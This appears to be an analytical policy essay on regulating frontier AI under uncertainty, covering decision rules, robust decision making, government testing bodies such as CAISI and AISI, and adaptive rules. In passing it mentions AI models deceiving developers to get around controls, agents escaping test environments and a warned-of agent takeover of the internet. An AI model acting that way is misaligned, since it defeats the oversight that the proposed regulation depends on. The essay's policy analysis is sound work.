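
The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies restriction before the harm is proven. The version that governments adopted in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version, which many environmental campaigners favour, requires people who want to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The bill by Sanders and Casar to prohibit superintelligence comes close to this stricter version.

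A strict reading of the precautionary principle would rule out all three policies in the table, because each leads to losses in the dangerous future. That leaves a ban on frontier AI. But a ban gives up the benefit of 100 that AI would bring in the benign future, and if some of that benefit is new medicine, people will die because of the ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strict principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions themselves.

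The cost-weighing version gives more guidance. Moving from hands-off to preparing avoids 160 of damage in the dangerous future and costs at most 3 in the others. Officials hardly need a probability to see that this is worthwhile. Moving on to licensing avoids only 20 more and could cost another 27, so they would again have to estimate how likely the danger is.

### The best worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that requires no probabilities. Officials choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcomes are −200 for hands-off, −40 for preparing and −20 for licensing, so under this rule the government should license now. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly judge a regulation by how badly it could turn out.

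The philosopher John Rawls, who used this rule in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only in the unusual case where the people choosing can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and have other options that could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. AI policy arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, because the difference between 70 and 100 in the benign future could mean many cured patients. The rule ignores this difference, so licensing would still come out best even if it scored 0 in the benign future.

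### The smallest maximum regret

A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score any available policy gets in that future. Officials who use the minimax regret rule find each policy's largest regret across the futures and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret in a plateau | Regret if fast and benign | Regret if fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
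|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 1 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| License now | 4 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The government should therefore prepare. Like picking the policy with the best worst case, this rule needs no probabilities, but it also counts missed benefits. A future that is equally bad under every policy has no effect on the choice, which is sensible because officials can't do anything about it.

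*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) traces the rule to Wald, Savage and the economist Charles Manski. Regret is easy to calculate for nine scores. But when officials must decide how to respond to data they haven't collected yet, mathematicians have found exact solutions for very few cases, and a computer has to approximate the rest.

Climate researchers use the rule fairly often. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares each candidate policy with the best possible policy in each state of the world, and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret across 100 values. As its title indicates, accounting for model uncertainty favours faster emissions cuts. The study also considers the smallest average regret, which gives less weight to a single bad case.

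### If the trigger fires late

Preparing scores well in the table because the strict rules come into force in time. Suppose instead that officials recognise the danger late and preparing scores −120 in the dangerous future.

| Decision rule | Choice if the trigger fires in time | Choice if it fires late |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, at 20%, 70% and 10% | Prepare (65.7) | Prepare (57.7) |
| Best worst case | License now (−20) | License now (−20) |
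| Smallest maximum regret | Prepare (20) | License now (30) |

The maximum regret from preparing rises from 20 to 100, while that from licensing stays at 30. Even a short delay could change the choice, because licensing has the smaller maximum regret once preparing scores below −50 in the dangerous future. Expected value is less sensitive, but the range in which preparing is best shrinks to between a 3.1% and a 17.5% chance of danger.

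Governments have good reason to expect some triggers to fire late. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that when everyone involved keeps information secret for as long as possible, a warning sign may not appear until it is time to act. Preparations may also take too long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that many of the measures it describes may not be ready if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

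### How far forecasters still disagree

That review, published in April 2026, finds that forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. But the review concludes that reasonable experts still disagree for substantive reasons, and it doesn't treat the earlier forecast dates as proof that transformative AI is imminent.

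The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published scenarios for 2030 this year that range from AI progress levelling off to speeding up. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD thought the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. The OECD didn't assign them probabilities.

Watney, who heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, explains in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* why informed people still disagree about the pace of AI progress. Some researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. But there is little written data from which a model could learn to close a business deal, and many kinds of research depend on slow experiments in the real world. Watney takes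 these obstacles seriously but notes that people had plausible reasons to expect a slowdown in each of the past three years, and almost every relevant measure of progress kept rising. That record justifies a lower, but nonzero, probability of a plateau.

Estimates of the danger are even further apart. The median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%, while Gan takes a figure of 75% from the AI Futures Project. These estimates don't all refer to the same event, so they can only be compared roughly with the payoff table. But someone who puts the danger at 5% or 10% would prepare, even if the trigger fired late. Someone who puts it at 75% would license now, and someone who puts it well below 1% would do neither.

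Watney thinks democratic politics has to settle conflicts over values, but that governments can hedge when people disagree about which future will come. Hedging works well in the table because preparing is a good policy across a wide range of probabilities. With more than three futures, officials need a systematic way to find out how wide that range is.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this after long arguments about computer models of war. In 1982 a British task force took two months to sail to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had occupied. Before the fighting began, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who built its combat simulations to predict the outcome. The model builders declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked what use insight was from a model whose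 predictions nobody could trust.

Robust decision making uses such models without asking them for a forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. The method has four steps, which people repeat until they find a policy they can accept:

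1. Officials and the people affected agree on goals, possible policies and the facts that nobody knows. They don't have to agree on probabilities.
2. A computer model tests each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a different combination of assumptions about the unknown facts.
3. Analysts search the results statistically for the conditions that separate success from failure. They might find that a policy fails only when two particular things happen together.
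4. Officials compare ways to fix the weakness and decide which are worth the cost. They may choose a policy with signposts, which are developments to watch for because they suggest that the conditions for failure are approaching.

A policy is robust if it does fairly well compared with the alternatives in many plausible futures. One measure of this is the number of futures in which its regret stays below some limit. In the payoff table, with a limit of 25, preparing passes in all three futures, and the other two policies pass in two each. If the trigger fires late, all three policies pass in two futures, so officials would have to compare how badly each one fails and how likely that failure is.

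### A water plan and a terrorism insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that ran to 2030. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

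The analysts varied six uncertain factors and found that a combination of three caused the high costs: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version in which the agency would compare expected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap became too large. Its first steps were the same as in the old plan, but the number of high-cost futures fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version and added more recycling and more storage of surplus water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. The cost results show that regular checks can remove most of a plan's weaknesses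 if the problem develops slowly enough for a check every five years. But they come from a model and are described by the people who developed the method, so they don't show how much money the agency actually saved.

RAND also studied a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress was considering renewing in 2007 and later renewed. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors in thousands of combinations and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved taxpayers money if Congress would otherwise pay the uninsured even a small amount.

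Analysts who compare a hands-off AI policy with licensing must make a similar assumption about how the government would behave after a disaster. If it would probably rescue victims at public expense and pass severe rules in a panic, a hands-off policy is worse than its supporters may think. Testing a range of assumptions would show how much this matters.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

The LessWrong proposal recommends simulating thousands of futures to test AI policies, though its author knows of nobody doing this. One such future could include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The effects would depend on whether the factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips and how the Dutch government controlled exports of chipmaking machines. Even ten such factors with only two possibilities each would produce 1,024 combinations, too many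 to write out by hand.

Others want to test policies with fewer, more detailed scenarios. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. Writing a scenario takes little effort and can reveal a missing step, such as a way to verify compliance with a treaty. But a policy that works in one scenario may fail in the next, and running large numbers of simulations is supposed to solve that problem.

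*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of planned responses to possible crises. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would then file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The filings could show, for example, that two companies were each relying on the other to shut down a service. Participants might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Companies have reasons to resist, because a published plan would limit their freedom and reveal how they weigh safety against profit.

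RAND has also published a broad strategy that takes a similar approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options as possible, rather than on winning the race or slowing progress.

None of these proposals has a track record like the water plan's. A water model can use decades of measurements of rain and groundwater, but nobody has comparable data on how developers respond to licences or how a new AI ability leads to harm. Thousands of runs of a poor model could make officials overconfident. If many policy groups adapted the same model, they could also all overlook the same danger, a risk noted in the LessWrong proposal.

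### The answer depends on the list

Someone who dislikes a result can often change it by adding another possible future to the analysis. Suppose officials add one in which slow licensing lets a hostile country take the lead, and licensing scores −150 there while the other policies score above zero. Preparing then has the best worst case. This works even if the new future is extremely unlikely, because the rule ignores probability.

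Adding a policy can also change the government's choice. Suppose officials consider a complete ban that scores 0 in every future. Its largest regret is 100, so they wouldn't choose it. But 0 is now the best available score in the dangerous future, so the largest regret from preparing rises to 40, while that from licensing stays at 30. The government switches from preparing to licensing because of a ban it has rejected. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff criticised the regret rule for this kind of reversal.

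Robust decision making reduces the problem by letting people with opposing views add the futures they fear and using a computer to search for cases that would overturn the result. But the computer can vary only what someone put into the model. A model of AI misuse by customers would have produced thousands of futures, none of which included the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Extreme outcomes can swamp everything

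If the dangerous future could end in human extinction, a score of −200 is far too mild. Suppose every score for that future is 5,000 times worse, so that hands-off scores −1,000,000, preparing −200,000 and licensing −100,000. The differences between the policies in the good futures then hardly matter. Licensing has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, and it has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 4,500.

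Nobody can measure a probability that small. An opponent of licensing could also add an extreme outcome of their own, such as a permanent dictatorship that uses its control of licensed AI to suppress every rival. The choice would then depend on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, so people could defend almost any answer.

This objection is strong against arguments from a one-in-a-million chance, but weaker when the probability is substantial. The median researcher's estimate is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 4,500. If that estimate is roughly right, the possibility of extinction ought to dominate the decision. A government could limit the influence of that possibility by capping the badness it assigns to any outcome, but setting the cap would mean judging how much human survival is worth.

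### What a burden of proof assumes

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he needs much more confidence in a prediction to recommend a costly public policy than to make a personal decision. Until he has it, he favours "no regrets" measures that would be useful however AI develops. Supporters of the strict precautionary principle instead put the burden of proof on those who say a technology is safe.

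Both standards weigh one kind of loss against another, though they can look like neutral rules about evidence. In the original table, leaving out the plateau, licensing does 30 worse than hands-off if progress is benign and 180 better if it is dangerous, so its average is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 14%. Someone who would license only if the chance of danger reached 80% is treating lost benefits as 24 times as important as equal damage. Someone who would drop licensing only when 99.9% sure of safety is treating damage as more than 160 times as important as equal lost benefits.

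The table leaves out Ball's reason for a high standard, which is that outdated rules are hard to remove. Officials who expect licensing to outlast its usefulness could lower its scores in the good futures, which would raise the threshold above 14%. But a reader replied to Ball's essay that caution about regulation can also commit a country to a harmful path, because the country may do nothing when action would have helped most. Officials who accept this argument would have to lower the score for hands-off in the dangerous future, which would lower the threshold.

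## What can a government build before it knows which rules it will need?

Preparing did well in the example of three futures because it cost little and left officials able to act. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposed a very ambitious version of this policy in *Radical Optionality* in April 2026. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on regulatory capacity, which is the staff, information, legal powers and technical means a government needs to regulate competently.

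### Four assumptions

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. A government needs years to build the institutions for that oversight, so it can't wait until the technology exists.

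The fourth assumption is the most important. A government that could hire experts and obtain companies' test results within a month could accept the other three and still wait. The first assumption is easier to accept than it seems, because it is only a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. When Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, he extended the period to about 15 years and said that even a small chance of such AI was enough.

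### Why not leave AI to the market, or restrict it now?

Winter and Bullock agree with free-market advocates that detailed early rules usually fail. But an unprepared government that suddenly had to act might burden companies without protecting anyone, so even a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to want competent regulators.

Winter and Bullock also reject a strict precautionary principle. Some of its supporters say that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits could be just as large, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. But this doesn't show that AI is as likely to prevent such a catastrophe as to cause extinction. To weigh these possibilities, they rely on a rule of thumb, which they call rough, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The historical record is biased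 on this question, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone.

Their last argument is political. In April they told supporters of strict rules that transparency laws were passing, while a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance. But in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These local restrictions are much weaker than a national moratorium, yet what was politically possible had clearly changed in seven months.

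### What each measure yields

| Measure | What the government gains | Main cost | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Outside experts examine companies' safety plans | Some loss of business secrets | California; New York from January 2027 |
| Confidential reports | Details too sensitive to publish | Company staff time; risk of leaks | EU; to a limited extent California |
| Audits | A check on what companies claim | Fees; auditors see trade secrets | Promised in the voluntary White House accord |
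| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that managers left out | Some frivolous lawsuits | California, for certain staff; EU, for breaches of EU law |
| Government testing | Evidence of its own | Salaries and computing power | US and UK, by agreement with developers |
| Secure information-sharing | Several agencies can act on one finding | Risk of leaks | US and UK testing bodies |
| Technical hiring | People who can interpret all of the above | Pay far above normal government scales | Furthest advanced in the UK |

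### State transparency laws

California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, and it requires a public report on each new frontier model. Developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

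Winter and Bullock note that developers were already publishing similar frameworks voluntarily. The law mainly prevents a company from quietly withdrawing its safety plan or ignoring it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though that is only a millionth of what the largest developers are worth.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the July attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify only under the remaining one. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions at length.

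New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report incidents, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports and should leave those to the federal government. The New York office will be a good test of that view.

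Companies complain that state laws create a patchwork of different duties. Winter and Bullock called this problem almost purely hypothetical in April, but each additional state law strengthens the complaint. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

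Congress could also override these laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The clause on state laws was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the outgoing Congress, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

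Winter and Bullock propose that Congress replace state duties one at a time, so that the bill creating a federal transparency rule would also override the state versions. They note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban on state rules with no federal replacement would probably last. Their proposal is a sound use of option value, because a national rule can always displace SB 53 later, while a state barred from legislating produces no evidence about what works.

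### Confidential reports and the abandoned federal rule

Some facts are useful to officials but dangerous to publish, such as how a company protects its model weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to write a detailed safety framework and a report on each covered model, and to send some of this material to the AI Office, while US state laws require much less.

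The Biden administration proposed a federal equivalent. Developers of the most advanced models would have reported their safety test results and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The companies would also have needed to run the tests and write them up, but frontier developers do most of that work anyway.

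None of the affected companies objected to reporting in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports and asked officials to handle them securely. Some conservatives objected to using the Defense Production Act as the legal basis, and the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Congress could solve the legal problem with a short statute.

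Reports cover only what officials think to ask about. Winter and Bullock describe the proposal as covering safety tests and protection against theft. A developer could have reported honestly on both without saying whether its own agents could get out of a test environment.

### Auditors and employees

Once companies have to disclose their plans, Winter and Bullock would add auditors to check whether each plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Compliance is much easier to check, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the ten tests it promised without knowing whether ten were enough. There is no agreed standard for how many are enough. The Great American AI Act would require every frontier developer to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, but Transformer notes that the developer could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

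Employees may know about dangers that an auditor never sees. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for disclosures about catastrophic risk only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risk. An engineer on another team who noticed a hole in a test environment might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but dangerous conduct in AI is often legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A developer could probably have legally released such a model without warning.

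Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close this gap by protecting employees who tell a government agency about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security. American railway workers already have comparable protection when they report hazardous conditions. EU law has protected reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, but it generally doesn't protect reports of dangers that involve no breach of EU law. The drawbacks are small compared with the possible benefit, provided the law directs disclosures to an agency that can keep trade secrets.

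### Two testing bodies

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both test frontier models, and neither can order a developer to do anything.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million, including a loan | About £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |
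| Link to political leaders | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government technology fund is lending it another $10 million over two years. Estimates of AISI's funding range from almost six times to ten times CAISI's, probably because some leave out the loan. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $800 million in total, or 80 times CAISI's regular annual funding.

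Mint's *AI oversight* calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, and the funding gap between it and other agencies is growing. The British budget of October 2026 gave it another £120 million, almost two years of its current spending (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the funding helps AISI find weaknesses, though CAISI may have given the companies findings that they didn't publish.

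CAISI's greater problem, which more money would not fix, is that nobody in government has to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among advisers and business leaders whom the president listened to. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

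A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Obernolte, believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't require the president's advisers to read CAISI's reports.

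Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would go much further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How strict the law is in practice would therefore depend on how many skilled testers the NSA has, since an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends unless it passes them first.

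### Sharing what officials learn, and hiring people who understand it

A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing, and AISI also works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Winter and Bullock want agencies to use such channels regularly before an emergency, because those that have never exchanged classified findings will struggle to start during one.

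Both countries are now planning bodies to learn from accidents. The October budget gives £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. In Washington, the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board could recommend changes but not regulate, and its findings would not make anyone liable. Companies may speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them. However, the board would need a majority vote to open each investigation, so its members could choose not to investigate an awkward incident.

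Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. Money helps least with hiring, however, because no government can match private pay. Bullock says Meta has offered AI researchers pay packages of $1 billion or more. For comparison, $1 billion would fund CAISI for ten years at the budget Obernolte prefers.

The practical alternatives rely on motives other than pay. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants experts to serve "tours of duty" in government. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists that officials could call on in an emergency. The reserve would be quick and fairly cheap, but many of its members would work for the developers under investigation or hope to return to them. A government would still need some permanent staff who could tell when the reservists' advice favoured their employers.

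### Does a 5% chance justify any budget?

Winter and Bullock write that even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost "a thousand times over". For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion for this to be true. A large improvement in humanity's prospects could be worth that much, but "some positive impact" might be worth far less.

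Suppose the programme, if it succeeds, would lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $50 billion. At a 5% chance of success, its expected benefit is $2.5 billion. Suppose also that officials might misuse their new powers to delay a good model for six months, which would cost society $100 billion. All figures in the table are hypothetical and in billions of dollars.

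| Programme | Expected benefit | Expected harm from misuse | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $1 billion, no misuse | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Costs $5 billion for the same effect, no misuse | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Costs $1 billion, 2% chance of misuse | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

So spending has a limit even if nobody misuses the powers, and a small chance of misuse can cancel the benefit. Raising the stakes doesn't solve the second problem, because if AI is important enough to make good oversight worth trillions, abuse of that oversight could cost trillions too. The essay text that Clark quotes in *Import AI 456* is more careful, using the phrase "an extraordinary amount" of money instead of an almost unlimited one.

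Current budgets are far below the limit. If $100 million a year for CAISI had the same 5% chance of the same effect, the expected benefit would be 25 times the cost. Misuse is the more serious objection, and Winter and Bullock partly accept it. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that the measures they do recommend mostly produce information and are hard to abuse.

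Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts this last claim because a determined government can often turn a modest power into a much more forceful one. Bullock concedes he can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers. For example, if a company had to report its test results, officials who disliked the company would have a list of weaknesses to use against it.

But keeping regulators weak doesn't protect companies either. In mid-2026 the administration used existing export controls to restrict frontier models, while CAISI, the agency that understood those models, was small and had little say. Overbearing officials can issue such orders without any testing staff. If CAISI had had more capacity and been free to publish its findings, companies, courts and Congress would at least have had expert evidence with which to challenge the restrictions.

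### An agenda that companies like

Industry has supported much of this programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a larger CAISI, and some leading developers have requested audit requirements. Clark agrees with every recommendation in the essay. *Budget Bytes*, published by the British technology trade body techUK, notes that techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the budget.

Winter and Bullock designed the measures to cost companies almost nothing and taxpayers a good deal. The public pays to test the products of trillion-dollar companies, which still decide when to release them. A levy on developers could shift part of this expense to them. A developer worth $1 trillion could cover the $100 million that Obernolte wants with 0.01% of its value.

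Broad support also helps these measures pass, and officials may learn more from a light duty that companies accept than from a strict one that companies fight in court for years. AISI and CAISI see models because developers let them, and that arrangement will be harder to sustain when a finding is expensive for the developer. A developer that expected a damaging result could refuse access or offer it too late to matter. The least burdensome fix would be to make access compulsory while leaving the release decision with the company. Gottheimer's bill combines compulsory access with a power to delay release, which companies have much more reason to resist.

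### Who decides when to use the powers?

The ability to regulate AI later is worth nothing if a government never uses it. Winter and Bullock describe in detail what governments should build, but say little about what should make them act. Bullock admits that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate for national security. One possible remedy is to write conditional rules in advance, but the essay mentions this only briefly.

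Readers who commented on Bullock's article in AI Frontiers saw the same gap. One worried about harms that have no clear moment of decision, such as when an automated system ranks a job applicant 47th instead of 12th. Nobody sues over one ranking, and after millions of them people may treat the result as normal. Government capacity built around catastrophic risk could miss these harms entirely.

Another reader doubted that agencies could build expert staff while the president controls them, and pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June on the Federal Trade Commission. The removal of Burns illustrates the problem. A president who doesn't want a warning can dismiss the person who would give it, however well funded the agency is. This strengthens the case for spreading capacity among Congress, the states, outside auditors and foreign partners such as AISI, even though that is less efficient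 than having one strong federal agency.

### Did the summer of 2026 call for more than preparation?

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They write that substantive regulation could become necessary and "politically inevitable" if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing.

The summer's incidents only partly met this condition. After the July attack, the danger was no longer speculative, but the damage was far below California's legal threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). In October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. That was more alarming, though the shutdowns were a precaution. Forecasters still disagree about whether transformative AI is imminent,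 and these events don't provide enough evidence to settle it.

Regulation isn't yet politically inevitable in Washington either. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and finds that members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers. But Trump has resisted tighter rules and argues that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). The British government said in October that it was examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

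The condition is also a poor guide to timing, because a government that waits for imminent danger will have to enforce new rules with whatever staff it has. The incidents justify at least the intermediate step of making some existing measures compulsory. Governments could require developers to report escapes from test environments even when nobody is hurt, and to let government testers examine those environments before dangerous evaluations begin. Officials would not need to predict what the next model will do to enforce either rule.

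Even this might come too late. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027. If Congress tripled CAISI's budget next spring, the agency would barely have begun hiring by then. Legislators who believe Amodei would have to rely mostly on people the government already employs. That is a good argument for having the NSA conduct the first compulsory reviews, as Gottheimer proposes, even though the agency is close to the military customers who may want fewer limits on AI.

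## How do rules written to change with events work?

A government that has hired testers still has to decide when to act on their findings, but it can settle part of that question beforehand. In adaptive regulation, lawmakers design rules from the start so that officials review and change them as evidence arrives.

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described an early version of such rules in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010). Under their definition, officials commit in advance to re-examine a policy, and they systematically gather new facts for the review. The new facts matter because a review without them mostly repeats the original argument. They searched US health, safety and environmental programmes and found few that met both conditions.

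In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish between discretionary and automatic adaptation. Under discretionary adaptation, officials review the evidence and decide what to change. Under automatic adaptation, the rule already contains the response, such as a tax that rises by a formula when pollution rises. Nobody can stall an automatic rule by failing to decide, but the people who write it have to know years ahead what the right response will be.

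*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because officials know little at first and the technology keeps changing. For possible catastrophes, it suggests that officials work through scenarios in advance, because reviews draw on what has already happened. It also warns that companies may get around a rule, so governments should prepare to cope with some of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

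### Five ways to build in change

| Method | How the rule changes | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials re-examine it by a set date | The old rule stays |
| Expiry date | The legislature has to vote to keep it | The rule ends |
| Delegated updating | An agency amends details within limits in the statute | The old rule stays |
| Supervised trial, or regulatory sandbox | A regulator relaxes a rule for a few companies and watches them | The trial ends and the ordinary rule applies |
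| Trigger | A condition stated in advance occurs | The new rule takes effect |

The right-hand column matters most because governments often do nothing. Under the scheduled review in California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), but the legislature can ignore them. Six of the eight EU digital laws that Schrepel compared in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* weaken their review clauses with phrases such as "where appropriate", and the reviews typically come only every three to five years. Delegated updating is faster in principle, but the European Commission has not yet used its power to update the AI Act's compute threshold.

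An expiry date puts the burden on a rule's supporters to get it renewed, but it doesn't guarantee a careful review. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. For AI, an expiry date would address Dean Ball's worry about outdated rules that nobody removes, but a deadlocked Congress could also let a safety rule lapse when it was most needed.

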